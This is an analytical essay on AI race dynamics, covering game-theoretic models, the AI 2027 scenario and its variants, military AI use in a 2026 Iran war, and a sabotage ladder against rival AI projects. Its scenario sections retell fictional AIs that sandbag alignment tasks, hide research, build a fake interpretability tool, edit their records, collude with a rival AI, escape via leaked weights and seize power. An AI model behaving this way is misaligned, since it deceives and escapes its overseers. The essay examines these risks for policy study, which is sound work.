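Each country cuts alignment work to the minimum if that work slows capability growth. Catalini and colleagues justify the formula by arguing that defeat by a rival is an immediate risk, while misalignment is a future one.

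But a country's security rises with its own capability whatever the value of *ψ*, so it would cut safety even if it did not care about its rival. Suppose capability reaches 8 with precautions and 10 without. At *ψ* = 0.5, each country's security is 4 if both take precautions and 5 if neither does, so by this measure both are better off without them. Both would prefer mutual caution only when *ψ* is above 1, as in a true prisoner's dilemma. The formula assumes that a government ignores the risk of losing control, so it is not evidence that a government that takes this risk seriously would also cut safety.

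### Whether fear can stop a race that has begun

David Tan, a finance researcher, reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, studies two players who are already racing and have to decide when to deploy. If the AI is aligned, the player who deployed it gets the prize *V*. If it is not, both suffer a disaster that costs them *D*. The probability that it is aligned is *π*, and deploying costs *I*. When the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

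- leader: *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*
- follower: −(1 − *π*)*D*

Both lines include the same expected loss from disaster, so it cancels out when a player compares them. Leading is better whenever *πV* is greater than *I*, no matter how bad the disaster would be.

Suppose the AI has a 50% chance of being aligned, the prize is worth 10, a disaster takes 20 from each player and deploying takes 1 from the leader. The leader's expected payoff is −6 and the follower's is −10. Both would be better off if nobody deployed, which would give them 0, but each would rather lead than follow. Tan calls the cases in which players deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region", which here covers every prize between 2 and 22. If a disaster took 100 instead of 20, the upper limit would rise to 102, so a worse disaster enlarges the region.

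The cancellation depends on the rival deploying an equally dangerous AI if the player waits. If the rival does so only with probability *r*, waiting carries an expected loss of 10*r* in the example, and deploying is better only if *r* is above 60%. If the loss from a disaster is 100, *r* has to be above 92%. The size of the disaster can therefore deter a player who thinks its rival might hold back, and the larger the disaster, the smaller that chance has to be for waiting to be the better choice.

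This result is compatible with RAND's, although Tan contrasts the two. In the RAND payoffs, too, accelerating is always better once the other country has accelerated, because the careful country suffers the shared harm anyway. Greater fear can make a race less likely to start, but it gives neither side a reason to stop alone. They would have to stop together, or at least each expect the other to stop.

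Fear of disaster can even speed up a developer that thinks it is safer than its competitors. If it believes its own AI would have a 60% chance of being aligned and its rival's only 50%, deploying first reduces the expected harm by a tenth of *D*, the size of the feared disaster. Tan calls this reduction the "saviour premium", and it grows with *D*. He sees the same reasoning in the leaders of Anthropic, xAI and OpenAI, who have each justified building advanced AI partly by the danger of leaving it to others. The reasoning is valid for a developer that really is safer, but if two developers each believe they are the safer one, both hurry and at least one is wrong.

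### How the length of a race matters

Countries can watch each other for years and change course in response, so Abraham and colleagues also model a race with many rounds. AGI might arrive in any round. Both countries start carefully, but if either accelerates, both do so for the rest of the race.

If the shared cost is 1, two countries that choose only once face a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 6 if both stay careful. A country that accelerates first gets 7 if AGI arrives before its rival responds and 5 if it does not. Ignoring any profits before AGI arrives, accelerating is worthwhile only if AGI is more than 50% likely to arrive before the rival can respond. If AGI is many years away and rivals notice each other's behaviour within months, the threat of retaliation can keep both careful. In *AI 2027*, superintelligence arrives ten months after the theft of Agent-2, so a rival that took six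 months to notice an acceleration would have little time to retaliate.

Profits earned during the race give a country less reason to accelerate if careful developers earn more because customers trust them, and more reason if fast releases win the market. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, another RAND publication, Root (2026) finds that risks that accumulate during the race could also create conditions for cooperation.

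*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses a different kind of model, in which developers copy whichever behaviour has been more successful. A developer that skips precautions moves *s* times as fast but has a probability *p* of a disaster in which it loses everything it has gained. Suppose *s* is 1.5 and the final prize is close and very large.

If everyone skips precautions, they win the prize 1.5 times as fast but lose it with probability *p*. As a group, they benefit as long as *p* is below 33%. A single developer has a stronger incentive to be careless. If its rival is equally likely to be careful or careless, a careless developer can expect three times as much of the prize as a careful one, even before counting its extra speed. With that speed included, carelessness is the better strategy until *p* reaches 78%. Between 33% and 78%, the group would do better with precautions,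 but its members learn to skip them. Han and colleagues think regulation is needed in this range.

Below a 33% risk of disaster, the paper concludes that safety rules would make everyone worse off. Applying that conclusion to superintelligence would be reckless, because developers in the model lose only their winnings in a disaster. If the prize is far away, everyday income matters more and careful developers do better. In that case, the paper's concern is too much caution when risk is low.

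*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) simulates the same race among developers with unequal numbers of connections. Carelessness became much less common when a few developers had many connections and most had few, so regulators might achieve a lot by influencing a small number of firms. The simulated populations had 100 or more developers, so the result may apply to the wider AI industry, but it is weak evidence about two governments or half a dozen leading companies.

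### A moratorium from self-interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to calculate when countries would choose to stop racing. In its model, two countries each choose either to race to superintelligence, with a 15% risk of losing control, or to pause until it is safe. A country gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 1 − *W* if its rival does, where *W* is the winner's advantage. If the winner loses control, both get −*C*.

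Racing against a country that pauses improves the odds of winning. If the two are equally capable and uncertainty about the technology is low, it raises a country's chance from 50% to 82%. The authors derive two thresholds for *C*. Above the lower one, a country prefers to pause if its rival pauses. Above the higher one, it prefers to pause even if its rival races. For two equally capable countries, their formulas give:

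| Assumptions | Both race | Trust dilemma | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all (*W* = 1), low uncertainty | *C* below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Above 8.9 |
| Smaller advantage (*W* = 0.7), low uncertainty | Below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | Above 5.9 |
| Winner takes all, higher uncertainty | Below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | Above 2.2 |

The lower thresholds are modest. Even if the winner takes everything, a government that thinks the harm from losing control would be twice the benefit of winning has no reason to race against a rival that pauses. Above the higher threshold, a country would pause even without an agreement, because the added danger of racing outweighs the chance of winning. This differs from Tan's result because a country that pauses here can still win, and its AI is safe if it does.

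The model also has an outcome called "subversion", in which the leader pauses and the follower races. Suppose the winner takes all, uncertainty is low, *C* is 2 and the leader is 0.2 ahead in capability. With this comfortable lead, the leader pauses whatever its rival does. The race is still unsafe because the follower cuts corners to raise its chance of winning from 12% to 38%.

The thresholds are not reliable estimates for the real United States and China. The 15% risk is a rough reading of expert surveys. The model also assumes that a pause makes superintelligence completely safe and that one of the two countries then builds it. A real moratorium might end before anyone had solved the safety problem, which would reduce the benefits of pausing.

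Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as costly. They cite open letters, the founding of government safety institutes and a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe. This shows that concern has grown, but not that leaders' estimates of *C* have passed any threshold. Demonstrations that AI is dangerous often also show that it is powerful, which can make winning look more valuable. Mythos alarmed the White House, but President Trump still worried that testing would hinder competition with China.

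### How well the models fit the real race

All the models that compare countries treat each country as one player with one set of preferences. But an American company's nearest rival is often American too, so a larger lead over China may not make it more careful. Company leaders may also value winning more than the public does, while everyone would suffer in a disaster. Roussel and colleagues note that politicians have contests of their own, such as elections, which can favour decisions that are bad for the country in the long run. In *AI 2027*, a committee of company leaders and officials votes on whether to keep using Agent-4, and its members have their own power at stake.

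The assumption that safety slows development is also uncertain. In *Racing to the Precipice*, each unit of safety reduces speed by a full unit. If it reduces speed by only half a unit, the rival has to give up twice as much safety to close the same gap, and the leader's safety doubles. With a gap of 0.1 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety rises from 0.2 to 0.4, and it reaches 1 if each unit of safety reduces speed by only a fifth of a unit. Some safety work probably slows development very little, since customers also want AI that does what they ask. But safety may slow development more during a takeoff, when a wait like the one Dario Amodei proposes would set a company back further. Research that lets developers take precautions with less delay would therefore weaken race pressure even if the two governments trusted each other no more.

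Governments also don't know the capabilities that the models take as given. Estimates of how far China is behind differ by several months. The models suggest that learning a rival is close behind can make a leader cut safety, while learning that the rival is keeping to a careful pace can make caution rational. Inspectors checking that a country was being careful would probably also learn something about its capabilities, so an agreement needs ways to check conduct that reveal as little as possible about who is ahead.

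The simplest games also leave no room for bargaining. Real governments can offer concessions on trade or Taiwan, share some of the benefits of AI, or promise restraint if the other side does the same. They can also threaten to sabotage a rival's project, which makes racing alone less attractive but could start a war. These offers and threats change the payoffs. Talks can matter even when the payoffs stay the same, because they can change how likely a government thinks its rival is to show restraint. In the trust dilemma with a shared cost of 4, a government should accelerate if it sees a 40% chance of restraint by its rival, but not if it sees a 60% chance.

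## How race pressure leads a government to deploy AI it cannot check

Game theory can show whether a given risk of disaster is worth taking, but a government has to estimate the risk first. In *AI 2027*, the executives and officials on OpenBrain's Oversight Committee have to decide in October 2027 whether to keep using Agent-4, although nobody can tell them how likely it is to be working against them.

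### The evidence against Agent-4

Agent-3, the older model that tests Agent-4, finds the first clue. Adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 should make them worse at everything, but they get better at some alignment tasks. One explanation is that Agent-4 had been doing these tasks badly on purpose and the noise disrupted this. Probes that read Agent-4's internal activity also suggest that it often thinks about deception and AI takeover, sometimes while it works on something else. OpenBrain's researchers have also deliberately trained misaligned models and found that their usual methods can neither reliably correct such a model nor detect it.

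None of this evidence proves much on its own. Probes give false alarms, and an AI that does alignment research has good reasons to think about deception. The deliberately misaligned models show that Agent-4 could hide bad intentions, but not that it has any.

More monitoring would not settle the question quickly. Copies of Agent-3 read every line of Agent-4's code, but Agent-4 is much smarter than they are and doesn't think in words. Checking its thoughts would also take a lot of compute. If the monitoring model needs a tenth as much compute to run as Agent-4 and gets 1% of the company's compute, it can cover only about a tenth of what Agent-4 does. Agent-4 also runs the company's cybersecurity, so it helps secure the systems meant to monitor it.

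### What the committee hears

The worried researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. They argue that years of progress are happening in weeks, that the project now depends on an AI that may be misaligned, and that continuing to trust it creates a serious risk of an AI takeover. They want to bring back Agent-3 and have it design a system that people can understand, even if that system is less capable.

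Other researchers and executives reply that the evidence is inconclusive and DeepCent is only two months behind. They argue that a slowdown would give up the American lead unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project, probably with military strikes, or negotiated a treaty at the last minute, and both options seem extreme. Some also think that even a misaligned Agent-4 could do little harm while Agent-3 monitors it in secure datacentres.

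The chief executive pretends to be neutral and suggests a compromise in which Agent-4 gets more safety training and better monitoring while work continues at almost full speed. The committee would not be able to tell whether the training had worked, because the warning signs would also disappear if Agent-4 had only learned to avoid the detectors.

The harms of wrongly stopping and wrongly continuing also look very different to the people voting. If they stop, they can predict when the US will lose its lead, and they personally lose power. If they continue, they can judge the danger only by following a chain of technical arguments. The vote is 6–4 in both endings, so two members changing sides would turn one ending into the other.

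### If the committee votes to continue

OpenBrain edits the document that describes how its models should behave, retrains Agent-4 a little, and the warning signs go away. Agent-4 then designs its successor, Agent-5, and gives it the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-4 has 300,000 copies working at 60 times human speed, while OpenBrain has about ten human alignment researchers with access to the project. Agent-4 does most of the design work openly, because learning to align Agent-5 with Agent-4 looks much like learning to align it with the company's rules.

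By November, Agent-5 is running inside the company. It has built a fake interpretability tool that gives the right answer in every test case but falsely reports that Agent-5's thoughts are harmless. It also tells the committee what it could do with more freedom, such as run power plants more efficiently, design profitable products and carry out untraceable cyberattacks on China. The committee thinks it can now win the race and gives Agent-5 more freedom. It keeps the monitoring system, which Agent-5 has largely designed by then.

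In December senior members of Congress, cabinet officials and military leaders get direct access to Agent-5. Most of them use it for hours a day because its advice is excellent. Officials who refuse to use it lose out to rivals who do, so they now face the same competitive pressure as countries. Agent-5 slants its advice slightly and trades favours among politicians. Within a few months it has information on everything important that happens in the government.

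In 2028 Agent-5 tells the American military that China is using AI to build new missiles, drones and the means for a nuclear first strike, and promises weapons to match them within months. The generals reluctantly take humans out of the loop. The Chinese AI makes the same case in Beijing, and the two AIs have secretly agreed to support each other against the humans. The weapons each country builds then appear to confirm the warnings from the other country's AI.

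Both governments also set up special economic zones where ordinary rules do not apply and AI plans production. The AI directs workers through phones and augmented-reality glasses, telling them where each part goes. By the end of 2028 the zones make a million robots a month and use most of their capacity to build more. The two governments' AIs then arrange a peace deal that puts a single AI they designed in charge. In mid-2030 that AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

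*AI 2027* puts the last plausible chance for people to stay in control in December 2027, long before the scenario's robots exist. The government could still shut Agent-5 down then, but the officials who would have to order it already rely on Agent-5 for advice. At every step, these officials expand the AI's use because of competition with China, and the AI Futures Project notes in its summary that persuading them was not very difficult, since they already wanted to.

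### If the committee votes to slow down

The committee keeps Agent-4 running at first. OpenBrain locks the memory that the copies share, so half a million of them have to write to each other in English. Weaker models read all the messages, and OpenBrain uses the lies they find to train a lie detector. Researchers then take saved versions of Agent-4 from different weeks, isolate them and ask each the same questions about its research. All of them answer that the work is too complicated for people to understand, but they contradict each other on the details. The researchers work out that Agent-4 has mostly solved interpretability and has been hiding the results. OpenBrain shuts it down.

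These steps turn inconclusive evidence into proof within weeks, while Agent-4 is still doing some useful work. Restricting the AI briefly to learn more about it was a less drastic option than giving up the lead, which the committee's debate had made look like the only alternative to full speed. A real government in the same position would have this option too.

The next step slows OpenBrain more, because Safer-1, whose reasoning people can read, speeds up research only 20 times, compared with 70 for Agent-4. A month of its work equals about nine days of Agent-4's, and by December OpenBrain has lost its lead. Safer-1 is still misaligned, but people would see any plotting in its reasoning. The researchers try many ways of training it and read its reasoning to see which rules it has really adopted. By January 2028 they have Safer-2, which is aligned and whose reasoning people can still read.

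The slowdown lasts only a few months. In February the president asks Safer-3 for advice, and it offers three strategies: do nothing, race hard, or make a deal with China. He chooses to race. Robot factories, AI-run economic zones and new weapons follow, as in the race ending, and by June Safer-4 is advising American diplomats through earpieces as they negotiate. The government hands over about as much control to AI as in that ending. People survive because the AI is aligned, but by then they can no longer check its alignment themselves.

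### When several companies are close behind

AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) changes two main assumptions. OpenBrain has two American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, only a month behind, and Agent-4 resists when people turn against it. The closer competition makes the story look more like the real industry in late 2026.

Competition leads the companies to sell powerful models sooner. A hospital network uses NeuroMorph's model to update its medication-dispensing software. The model removes a rarely used safety check to make the program faster, and four patients die. Its records show that it had identified the danger but hadn't reported it to the engineers. After protests, Congress requires the companies to give the Department of Energy their model weights for testing and provides $1.5 billion for research on how to understand and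 control AI. When the memo about Agent-4 leaks, the public and the government are much readier to take it seriously.

The president orders Agent-4 and Elaris's best model, Elara-3, to test each other. Elara-3 is aligned and becomes confident that Agent-4 is not. But Agent-4 has edited its own records and draws attention to everything suspicious that Elara-3 has done, so the human experts get an ambiguous result. The president still shuts Agent-4 down as "more likely than not to be misaligned", and the United States briefly falls behind China. He then transfers most of OpenBrain's compute to Elaris, which spends 20% of its compute on alignment and control, compared with the 3% OpenBrain had spent.

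His decision is easier to believe than the committee's 6–4 vote to slow down, because he has another American model to fall back on. A government loses much less by giving up a suspicious AI if another company's is almost as good.

Agent-4 has already prepared its escape. It lets Chinese hackers steal its weights and makes an alliance with the Chinese AI. Then it publishes the weights and writes to dozens of governments, offering to protect them from American domination. It tells them they are free to refuse but will fall behind the countries that accept. More than a dozen accept, and many let it control the targeting of drones and missiles. Race pressure thus sways even countries that have no hope of building such an AI themselves. In the end, the misaligned AIs estimate that they have only a 10% chance of taking over, and they settle for three-quarters of outer space.

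This ending is better for humanity than the race ending, partly because the scenario assumes that alignment is slightly easier and the American government somewhat more competent. Its main writer is also more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the team. Daniel Kokotajlo finds the events a little too fast and too hopeful. He also concedes that his own slowdown ending is flawed because Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies". If Agent-4 would really fight back, locking its memory and questioning its copies would also warn it that it had little time left.

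### AI in the 2026 war with Iran

The US military used AI heavily in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, though no government has an adviser like Agent-5. The military's Maven system helps intelligence officers find possible targets. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, according to a White House count cited in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. That is about 340 targets a day.

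On the first day, missiles hit a primary school in the town of Minab. A UN mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). An internal military investigation soon reached the preliminary conclusion that the United States was responsible and had used outdated targeting data. Human Rights Watch argued in *Iran* (2026) that using such data showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. The investigators sent findings to the regional command in April, according to Egypt Independent, but by late October the Pentagon had not published its inquiry.

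Accounts of AI's part in the strike have changed over time. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that the cause was probably ordinary human error, not new technology. In September, Bloomberg reported that people involved in the inquiry blamed causes including old satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. It also reported that Maven had recommended the site. Erfan (2026) retells Bloomberg's investigation, but the headline, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, goes further than the findings. David Petraeus, a retired American general, believes that a human made the final decision. These accounts can all be true, because a person can approve a target that software has recommended from old data.

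Three sources told CNN that the targeting platform had warned officers to recheck old intelligence, and that they repeatedly ignored the warnings for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Checking 340 targets a day for an hour each would take about 43 analysts working eight-hour shifts. The US military could surely find that many people if it thought the check mattered enough, even though the first day was probably busier than average and trained analysts may be scarce.

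Better image recognition would not have corrected an old record that described a school as part of a naval base, so Maven's known error rate is less relevant to this case than it may seem. Pentagon data published in 2024 showed that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to Air Force Times. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather, though it may have improved since then. The figures do show that a military will use a system less accurate than its own staff if it is much faster.

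Central Command, which ran the operation, responded by tightening its procedures and using more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). This may be right. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes some experts' hope that automatic comparison with public maps would flag such mistakes for human review. People can test such a tool on thousands of known buildings, but they have no such test for an AI adviser's loyalty.

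Minab is therefore good evidence for one step in the scenarios, where people in a hurry approve a system's output and skip checks they know about. It is not evidence about misaligned AI, because nobody has suggested that Maven was pursuing its own aims.

### How Washington weighs speed against checks

Weeks before the war, the Pentagon, which the administration now calls the Department of War, made fast adoption of AI its official policy. Its January 2026 strategy describes the change as "a race", according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. The department's memo required the leading projects to report progress every month and give a first demonstration within six months (Department of War, 2026). Every military department and command had 30 days to choose at least three more projects to speed up. The plan also gives all staff access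 to generative AI and introduces AI agents for internal work, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Unveils AI Acceleration Strategy*.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said of the plan, "Speed wins." He announced measures of how quickly each project deploys AI and said the department would now treat barriers in testing and contracting as "operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. Delay can cost soldiers' lives, but this rule makes testers justify asking for another month and may let officials skip tests without explanation until something goes wrong.

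In a sentence critics often cite, the strategy tells officials that moving too slowly is more dangerous than "imperfect alignment", according to Inkstick's *The Pentagon’s AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy*. This resembles the view of the majority on the Oversight Committee. But the strategy is largely about bureaucratic delay, so "alignment" may mean agreement among offices rather than the goals of an AI. The sentence shows a strong preference for speed, but not a decision to deploy AI that officials believe to be misaligned.

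The same administration has also asked for checks. A national security memo from President Trump makes assurance a condition of contracts, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. The AI must be reliable, work in unexpected conditions, follow the commander's intent and remain controllable. The government does the testing itself, whereas the Biden administration relied on a civilian standards body. This gives military users more say over how strict the tests are.

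Officials have sometimes given up speed. The White House asked OpenAI to restrict the release of GPT-5.6, and in March, during the war, the Pentagon ordered its staff to stop using Claude within 180 days. So the military does not yet depend on any one model as much as the officials in *AI 2027* depend on Agent-5. But the Pentagon gave that order because of the supplier's conditions, not because of a safety warning, and it could buy from several competitors. Nobody has yet faced the committee's choice, in which the model under suspicion is also much better than any other.

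Even if officials insisted on full testing, testers might not be able to tell whether a model is controllable, which would limit the use of any requirement that it be so. The UK's AI Security Institute has reported serious misconduct by a frontier model during one of the institute's tests. It says that such models are becoming harder to oversee, partly because they solve more problems without visible reasoning.

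### The three dangers of a race

A country in an arms race usually faces two risks, falling behind and ending up at war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that a race to superintelligence adds a third, the loss of human control, and that an analysis that leaves this out is badly incomplete.

Rendall and colleagues begin with the familiar risks of a race. At most one country can win, and it may not be the United States. Racing also makes war more likely, because AI is harder to count than missiles and the two sides can easily disagree about who is stronger. Automated weapons leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. Several governments have promised to keep humans in charge of nuclear launches, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would do so, since automation might appeal to a weaker state that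 was losing ground. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating such decisions.

A race increases the risk of losing control of AI. It shortens the time available for safety research and takes money and staff away from it. It encourages secrecy, so fewer outsiders can find mistakes. It also makes it harder for American and Chinese researchers to work together, and it may reward whoever is least careful. If five developers each have a 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous AI to be safe, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is 41%.

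Rendall and colleagues explain why officials might knowingly take such a gamble by quoting three other writers, who compare it to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". A government that believes defeat would be unbearable may tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control. In the Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy*, one team argued along these lines that technological inferiority was the most dangerous risk and that an imperfect strategy today was better than a perfect one tomorrow. The opposing team also thought fast development was crucial, but doubted that rapid acceleration would make the country safer.

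Rendall and colleagues also criticise Leopold Aschenbrenner's plan to build a large lead and use part of it to work on safety. The plan assumes that China would let the United States get that far ahead without going to war, and that the US government would want to use its lead for safety. They say the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned. Its requirement that military AI be controllable is some evidence against this, but the requirement applies only to AI the government buys, not to what companies are building.

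Their warning about complacency applies especially well to *AI 2027*. If early systems behave well, people may stop worrying too soon, as many have about nuclear weapons because no nuclear war has happened. In the race ending, after years of false alarms, people no longer take the safety researchers seriously by 2028, and this helps Agent-5 more than any of its deceptions.

The paper does not treat disaster as certain. It cites a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043, though most respondents thought it less likely. Its advice does not depend on an exact probability. It recommends that the United States work on safety, both independently and with China, and avoid provoking a race that China may not have joined. Whoever deploys superintelligence first would then be more likely to know how to align it.

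### Whether the rest of the story is plausible

Many readers find it easy to believe that the committee would keep using Agent-4 but hard to believe that a takeover would follow. Every safeguard in the race ending fails, and the AI hardly ever makes a serious mistake. *AI 2027* partly answers this doubt in an appendix, without assuming that a superintelligence could talk anyone into anything. It argues that the plot would work even if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist, because important people already believe what it tells them and have other things to worry about.

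This is a good answer for the early steps, since lobbyists persuade governments all the time. It is weaker for the later steps, where the AI has to deceive the rest of the world for more than two years without a single leak or failed plan. The writers compare predicting Agent-5's strategy to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. That is a reason to take Agent-5's chances seriously, but it isn't evidence that this strategy would work. The writers are also unsure about Agent-5's goals, and think an AI like Agent-4 might care about people to some extent.

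Another objection, which Rendall and colleagues also mention, is that armed forces and factories adopt new technology slowly. War can speed up adoption, as it has in Ukraine's drone industry, but only for technology that works. A Ukrainian developer quoted by Air Force Times said automatic targeting finds fewer than half of targets because of camouflage. American forces have adopted AI fastest for finding targets and for office work, where it needs little new hardware.

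The speed of robot production is the hardest part of *AI 2027* to believe. The scenario notes that American factories build about a million cars a month, so converting a tenth of those factories might produce 100,000 robots a month. It compares this to the conversion of factories in the Second World War and assumes that superintelligent managers would do it about five times as fast. This is possible in principle, but robots need motors and sensors that come largely from China, and in the scenario the two countries are preparing for war.

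Slower factories would postpone the takeover but not necessarily prevent it, because Agent-5 prefers a safe plan to a quick one. The extra years would help only if people used them to find out what the AI was doing, and in the race ending they have stopped looking.

Critics can also fairly call AI 2027's slowdown ending too easy, because about three months after the vote, OpenBrain has an aligned AI roughly as capable as the October version of Agent-4. AI 2027 explains that AIs do most of the work and make research 20 times faster, so three months contain five years of ordinary research. It agrees that hundreds of top researchers would need many years to do this without AI.

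But the multiplier measures progress in making AI more capable, and Agent-3 was worse at alignment research than at capabilities research because it had less practice and success in alignment is harder to recognise. The method also requires a model that shows its real reasoning. The UK institute's findings suggest that capable models are moving away from this, so a company might have to give up more performance than OpenBrain did, with a rival just as close. AI 2027 says its slowdown ending is not a recommendation, although it does endorse the committee's decision to slow down.

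## Sabotage, strikes and war by the side that falls behind

*AI 2027* concludes that a race to superintelligence will end in war, a deal or "effective surrender". It predicts that the leading country will gain a decisive technological and military advantage unless something stops it. Other countries can foresee this, so they push for an agreement. If they cannot get one, they may choose to fight while they still have a chance.

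### Why a growing lead gives the weaker side a reason to act early

*My Takeaways From AI 2027*, an essay by one of the scenario's co-authors, compares this to the start of the nuclear age. If Russia has no nuclear weapons and hears that America will have them next year, it can surrender or make a desperate attempt to destroy the American programme. If America already has them and Russia is a year away from getting them, America can attack at once or give up its advantage and accept a cold war.

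The same situation can lead to a deal, an attack or surrender. Suppose the weaker government values its present independence at 100 and thinks an attack on the leader's AI project has a 40% chance of preserving it. War would do it 20 worth of damage whether or not the attack succeeds, so attacking is worth 40 − 20 = 20. If it trusts the leader to leave it something worth 30, it accepts a deal. If it expects to keep only 10, it attacks. If the attack's chance of success then falls to 25%, attacking is worth only 5, and the government settles for the 10, which amounts to surrender.

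As the lead grows, the trailing government's chance of winning a fight falls every month, so if it might fight, it has a reason to do so soon. The growing lead also makes a deal harder to trust, because the leading country can promise concessions today and take most of them back once it is stronger.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) recall in *Superintelligence Strategy* that even Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States did neither, and accepted the Cold War instead. But in both cases the country considering the attack was the stronger one and could safely wait, whereas the claim in *AI 2027* is mainly about a weaker country that thinks waiting is too dangerous.

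### How the two countries escalate in *AI 2027*

In AI 2027, by mid-2026 Chinese Party officials are discussing a blockade or invasion of Taiwan, months before China steals Agent-2. After the theft, American cyberattacks on DeepCent fail, and both countries move forces around Taiwan.

In *AI 2027*, the failure leaves Washington with more dangerous options. In August 2027 the White House asks the Pentagon to plan strikes on Chinese datacentres as a last resort. Doves in Beijing suggest trying again to steal the leading model, perhaps by getting people into an American datacentre. Hawks want action against Taiwan, whose chipmaker TSMC makes more than 80% of American AI chips in the scenario.

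In the branch of *AI 2027* where OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4, DeepCent is three months behind by November. The General Secretary realises that American AI could soon make it easy to overthrow his government, and Chinese safety researchers have also frightened him about misalignment, so he offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders argue that the president should not stop while he is winning, and he agrees. By the scenario's logic, China should now fight or give in, but it instead joins an arms build-up that ends when the two countries' AIs arrange a sham peace.

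In the slowdown ending, war comes closer, and China considers it after OpenBrain takes over its American rivals' compute. By December both companies' security is so good that neither side's hackers can do much, and China was preparing to invade Taiwan anyway. Diplomats discuss several kinds of agreement, but the two governments choose none of them.

Two months later, the leading side is the one carrying out sabotage. OpenBrain's AI has pulled ahead, and hundreds of thousands of copies plan and carry out attacks that slow Chinese progress by 40%. *AI 2027* gives DeepCent a research multiplier of 150, against OpenBrain's 200. If the 150 leaves out the effect of the sabotage, DeepCent's real multiplier is 90, and the American lead grows by 110 months of ordinary research each calendar month instead of 50. AI sabotage may therefore favour the country with the better AI, which would make it harder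 for the weaker side to use sabotage to restrain the leader.

### What an attack on Taiwan would achieve

An invasion would stop the flow of new chips but leave existing datacentres running, so its effect on the race depends heavily on when it happens. An invasion in August 2027 would leave the United States with about 73% of the compute it would otherwise have had in December 2027, when superintelligence arrives in the race ending. An invasion in mid-2026 would leave it with 25%. These figures assume that American compute would otherwise double every nine months, about the recent pace, and that an invasion stops all growth. The real effect would be smaller, because some chips come from elsewhere.

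By August 2027 the hawks are therefore too late to slow OpenBrain much, but they could still start a war with the United States, and China would lose the Taiwanese chips that smugglers bring in. An invasion in mid-2026 would do far more damage to American AI, but Chinese leaders would be risking war over a technology whose importance was still in doubt. In *An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline*, a forum post that reuses the fictional OpenBrain, China is short of chips and invades Taiwan in late 2026. It is now late 2026, and no invasion has happened.

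### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang think fear of sabotage could stop a race before it gets this far. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was running the defence contractor Scale AI when they wrote the paper. They call their idea mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither side could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return. Under MAIM, a state that tries to be the first to build superintelligence has to expect its rivals to disable the project before it is finished.

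Rivals have a reason to sabotage an AI project whether it succeeds or fails. If the developers lose control of their AI, everyone is in danger, and if they keep control, they can dominate everyone else. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set three in a million as the highest acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to keep the risk from AI near that figure. If one government accepts a much higher risk, its rivals bear that risk without any say in the decision, and sabotage may be their only way to prevent it.

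The paper describes a ladder of increasingly severe actions. The last column lists a limit on each one as a deterrent.

| Action | Examples | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading developers' messages and hacking their phones | Does not slow the project |
| Covert sabotage | Corrupting training data, making chips fail more often | The victim may not realise that anyone attacked it |
| Open cyberattacks | Disabling cooling systems or power plants, deleting code | Hard against disconnected sites |
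| Physical strikes | Missiles against datacentres or their power plants | The victim may strike back |
| Wider hostilities | Attacks on many datacentres, threats to other assets | Close to open war |

Hendrycks and colleagues say that MAIM already describes the situation of the leading AI powers, so it needs no long treaty negotiations. States only have to recognise how vulnerable their projects are. The result could be a stalemate that postpones superintelligence, but only if a government can see a rival's progress and stop it without starting a war.

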